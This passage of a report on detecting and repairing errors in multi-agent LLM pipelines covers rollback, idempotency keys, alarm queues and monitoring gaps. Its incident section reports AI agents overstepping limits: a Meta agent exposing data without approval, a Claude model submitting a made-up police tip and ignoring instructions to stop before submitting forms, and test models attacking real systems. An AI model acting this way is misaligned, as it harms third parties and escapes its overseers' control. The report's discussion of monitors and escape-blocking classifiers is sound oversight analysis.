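| Retry with the result of the last attempt | 39% | 20% |
| Retry with the agent's own reflections | 45% | 27% |
| AgentTether, guidance only | 60% | 47% |
| AgentTether, guidance and reminders | 69% | 59% |

The reminders were useful because agents gradually stopped following the guidance. Immediately after receiving it, 99% of the agents complied, but by the fifth tool call only 71% had never broken it, and by the thirteenth fewer than half. Too many reminders could also do harm. In banking, reminders repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone had not, with an average of about 11 reminders per task. They also prevented the repair of three tasks that guidance alone had repaired, with an average of 29 reminders per task.

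These repair rates depend on knowing that a run has failed. The benchmark's evaluator identified the failed runs and ended the retries once an attempt succeeded. In a real pipeline, a silent failure would not trigger AgentTether. AgentTether also acts too late to prevent harm from the first attempt, since the financial report would already have gone to investors. It is better suited to work that stays inside the company until somebody has reviewed it, while COCO can correct an output before the run ends.

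### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't retrieve a sent message or a payment, so for some errors even an immediate alarm after the action is too late. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs state by state and could establish the exact point of no return for nine errors. In all nine, that point was the wrong action itself, so the check had to come before the action. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run. Faster detection could not have made either group more fixable.

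A rollback can cause new harm by repeating an action. Suppose an agent makes a payment, the confirmation gets lost, and the system returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent may then pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the benchmark UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeated request. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching a key to every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The key should be tied to the task step, not calculated from the request's wording, because the agent may word its second request differently.

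When an action has already taken effect, the remaining option is a compensating action, such as a refund, a cancelled order or a corrective email, which offsets the harm without erasing what happened. Planarian, another system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, records a compensating action for each change to a remote service and carries these out during a rollback. Compensation can fail, for example if a supplier refuses to cancel an order. It can also be incomplete, since an investor may have traded on the first report before the correction arrived.

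People affected by the error need to know about it, and most agents can't be relied on to tell them. In the customer-service part of *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs without a repair plan, but no other model did so in more than 6%. Agents can also complete a task without repairing the error. In another part of the test, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own evaluation left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

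### From the alarm to a corrected report

Suppose the accounts tool correctly returns costs of $40 million, but the Researcher copies the figure as $30 million. The judge misses the error at the first two handoffs and flags it in the Writer's draft. By then, the Analyst has also sent a colleague the 40% profit margin. The system saves a checkpoint after every tool result and handoff and keeps provenance records, so tracing the error takes almost no time.

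| Clock | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 s | The tool returns $40 million; the system saves a checkpoint |
| 15 s | The Researcher writes $30 million |
| 35 s | The Analyst messages the 40% margin to a colleague |
| 64 s | The judge flags the Writer's draft |
| 66 s | The Reviewer has stopped; the Researcher restarts from the 10-second checkpoint |
| 76 s | The Researcher reports $40 million |
| 96 s | The Analyst finishes a new table with a 20% margin |
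| 100 s | The table passes its check; the system sends the colleague a correction |
| 136 s | The Reviewer approves the new report |
| 140 s | The report passes its last check, and the email goes to investors |

The backward trace leads from the draft to the $30 million cost figure, which does not match the tool result. The forward trace leads from that figure to the Analyst's table, the message to the colleague, the draft and the Reviewer's unfinished work. The revenue figure of $50 million is unaffected. The checkpoints from 20, 40 and 60 seconds contain the wrong costs, so the system returns to the one from 10 seconds.

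Following Dubey's result, the system notifies the Researcher that the cost figure doesn't match the tool result, but doesn't supply the tool's number. The judge has already missed this error twice, so ordinary code compares the new figure with the tool result before the Analyst receives it. If the new figure is also wrong, the system escalates the case to the accountant.

If the judge had caught the error at the first handoff, with an alarm at 24 seconds, the email would have gone out at 100 seconds instead of 140 after the same repair. The Analyst would have stopped at 26 seconds, before messaging the colleague.

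## Monitoring delays in deployed systems

A judge can return a verdict in seconds, but operators in several documented incidents took from 45 minutes to several months to find and contain a fault. Among the incidents below, Knight Capital's trading failure involved no AI and the others involved agents working alone, so they aren't evidence of how errors spread between agents. They do show how long people take to notice a fault and act on it, and operators of a multi-agent pipeline would probably face similar delays.

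| Incident | Fault | Operator notices | Containment | Slow link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | About 9:30 a.m. | About 10:15 a.m. | Response |
| Meta's internal agent, 2026 | March | Within about 2 hours | After about 2 hours | Probably detection |
| Claude's security tests, 2026 | April or earlier | 23 July | 23 July | Detection |
| False police tip, 2026 | 18 July | 28 September | A spam filter stops the tip | Detection |

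### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker. Its software included a router that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, reconstructed a failure at the firm in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old program called Power Peg, and the new orders happened to switch it on. Power Peg no longer kept count of the shares it had traded, so it went on sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

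| Clock, 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts to email staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens and the faulty server floods it with orders; senior staff see a large position building up |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 a.m. | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop |

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 per second. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

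Knight could have found the problem before the market opened, when its system sent 97 of the error emails, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, Knight detected the problem quickly but responded slowly. The SEC found that Knight's risk monitor depended entirely on people watching it. The monitor raised no automatic alarms, did not display each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account accumulating the positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router.

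The staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, because the old program then ran on those as well. If they had disconnected the router first, a wrong diagnosis would have delayed the repair but caused no further trades.

A simple rule comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault within seconds, but the SEC notes that Knight had no such control. Another part of Knight's software had already recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this on to the router. Knight is the closest of these cases to an agent pipeline because one component had information that the next one needed.

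### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent a routine question. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the agent's faulty guidance led the engineer to make a large amount of company and user data visible to employees who would not normally have access. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) adds that the agent acted without approval.

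The incident lasted about two hours, according to both accounts. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that the data was exposed for two hours before anyone caught it, which suggests that detection took most of that time.

Having a person between the agent's advice and the exposure did not prevent the harm. The engineer had asked because they needed help, so they may have been poorly placed to judge the answer. A rule that checked the access change itself could have held it back, whether the agent or the engineer made it.

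### A police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a form describing a sighting it had made up.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Detection accounted for almost 90% of the delay.

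The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The website's spam filter, which was not part of Anthropic's monitoring, contained the fault long before Anthropic knew about it. Officials did not explain why the filter caught the tip, so nobody can assume it would catch another.

The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. More careful wording might not have been enough. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a different evaluation in which the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Software that held back every outgoing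 form would have stopped the submissions in both cases. After finding the tip, Anthropic ended the test process and added a validation step, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Anthropic was also slow to detect failures in its security tests but quick to respond. During these tests, Claude models attacked real organisations' systems because someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all such tests the same day, but the earliest incidents found by then dated from April. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that a later search found another incident from January, which the company disclosed in September. The April-to-July cases ran without the classifiers and monitoring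 that Anthropic normally uses for released models.

Searching old records is also a large job. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find these four incidents (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would have raised about 480 false alarms in that search.

### Records that leave out the evidence

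A monitor can use only what a system records. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* (2026), Partnership on AI found that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need to monitor their agents. If a company links agents built on two frameworks, it may get a detailed trace from one and very little from the other.

A common format for monitoring records would help. OpenTelemetry, an open project, maintains one for ordinary software. Its *AI Agent Observability* explains that agent frameworks differ in how they produce these records. Some, such as CrewAI, have the format built in. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) reports that work to extend the format to agents is still in progress.

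Even a complete trace in the existing format can miss a silent failure. A trace consists of spans, each of which records an operation's start and end times, the operation that called it, and some labels. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that spans do not capture the reasoning behind an output or the age of the information an agent retrieved from memory. An outdated memory at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18, and the spans in between would all look normal.

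Some platforms keep much less than this. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists eight gaps in the monitoring tools of Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. Developers have to request the logs repeatedly instead of receiving them as they appear, and the platform keeps only the most recent logs and has no alerts for unusual behaviour. If a developer requests the logs every ten minutes, a monitor receives each entry an average of five minutes late. If a fault is discovered only after 72 days, as in the case of the police tip, the relevant log may no longer exist.

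Good records alone do not stop a fault from spreading. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) observes that tools for logging and tracing agents collect data for later inspection but do not influence the run. Knight's risk monitor had the same limitation.

### Evidence split between companies and teams

A single company rarely holds all the records of a run. Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Several companies hold data about these steps and do not share it with each other. If the credit agency's agent returned the wrong person's history, the bank's log would show only that a history had arrived.

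Responsibility for monitoring can be just as divided inside a company. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports on a 2026 survey by the monitoring software vendor Splunk of 2,050 IT and engineering staff. Of those surveyed, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible for it. As a result, an alarm can reach a team with no authority to stop the agent.

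Many organisations also use agents as monitors without knowing how well they do the job. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from the same survey that 62% of respondents used agents to diagnose outages, while 56% could not measure the quality of agents' output. Without that measurement, an operator can't know the monitor's recall or false-alarm rate. Splunk has an interest in finding such gaps, but 86% of respondents said AI had helped them detect problems faster, while 14% said it had made problems harder to detect and resolve.

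### The cost of watching everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and message between agents would be impractical for the bank because of the cost of storing and processing so much data. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on the agents that could do the most harm. They also point to network security, where engineers learned to record a sample of the traffic, such as one packet in 1,000.

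Sampling one item in 1,000 works for faults that recur. If an attack sends a million packets, about 1,000 of them will be in the sample, but a single wrong cost figure would have a 99.9% chance of being missed. A pipeline's operator could sample routine reasoning steps but should keep every handoff and every action with an outside effect.

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" check a model's outputs for policy violations in real time. Running them on all traffic originally raised the company's computing costs by 23%. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic has cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flags. If the heavier analysis still adds 23% to the computing costs of the traffic it examines, it can run on no more than about 4% of traffic, so the saving depends on the light check flagging very little.

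### How false alarms lengthen the queue

The slowest part of many monitoring systems is waiting for a person to review an alarm. Suppose one accountant reviews every alarm from the financial pipeline and takes 15 minutes on average, so they can review four per hour. Each hour, the monitor raises one correct alarm and wrongly flags some of the 100 healthy outputs it checks.

If alarms arrive at random, and the accountant takes them in order and needs longer for some than for others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

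*wait in hours = a / [c(c − a)]*

Here *a* is the number of alarms per hour and *c* is the number the accountant can review per hour.

| Healthy outputs flagged | Alarms per hour | Accountant's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 25% | 5 min |
| 1% | 2 | 50% | 15 min |
| 2% | 3 | 75% | 45 min |
| 2.6% | 3.6 | 90% | 2 h 15 min |
| 2.8% | 3.8 | 95% | 4 h 45 min |
| 3% or more | 4 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

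Every row has the same number of real faults, but the average wait triples when the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 2.6%, because the accountant then has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. The review takes another 15 minutes on average. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still triple.

Adding a second accountant to share the queue cuts the wait at a false-alarm rate of 2.6% from 2 hours 15 minutes to about 4 minutes. Each accountant would then have nothing to review for just over half the day, and a manager could easily mistake this spare capacity for waste.

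The formula also assumes that reviewers stay equally quick and careful throughout the day, but security teams' experience suggests they don't. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% for burnout among staff in security operations centres. These analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

### Whether to wait for a person

Supporters of human review argue that some alarms require judgement that software can't be trusted to make. Srikumar and Nguyen note that if a monitor flags the bank's agent for rejecting a client, somebody has to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory, which takes expertise in banking as well as skill in sorting alerts. The EU's AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

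Some companies seem to have become more cautious about letting AI agents change live systems without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either allowed some changes to live systems with only automated checks or were preparing to allow them within a year. In August, the share was 56%. A different mix of respondents could account for part of the drop.

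The opposing argument is that people are too slow to stop a cascade. The accountant's 15-minute check takes far longer than the financial pipeline's whole run. Knight's staff were watching from the first minute and could not prevent the loss. The SEC found that the firm had broken a rule requiring automatic controls to block erroneous orders before they reach the market. It did not fault Knight for having too few people monitoring.

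If an action takes only seconds, the system has to stop it automatically, but a person can decide later whether to release it. Anthropic adopted this order after its security tests went wrong. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

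Halting first protects investors from the wrong report, but it makes healthy reports wait in the accountant's queue. With a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and one accountant, flagged reports would be on hold for an average of two and a half hours. An average of about nine reports would be on hold at any time, six or seven of them healthy. A second accountant would reduce the average number on hold to about one. An operator who can't afford a second accountant could hold only reports with high stakes or irreversible effects, and let the others continue and review them later.

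A study of 30 widely used agent systems, led by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, found no documented way to interrupt a running agent in several of them, including Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx (InfoCom, *Μελέτη του MIT αποκαλύπτει κινδύνους στα συστήματα agentic AI*, 2026). For many business agents, it was also unclear whether anyone could monitor individual actions in real time. Operators of agents with no documented way to interrupt them need an outside control, such as a gate on the agent's network connection or a way to revoke its passwords. They also have to decide in advance when staff may use that control, guidance that Knight's staff did not have.
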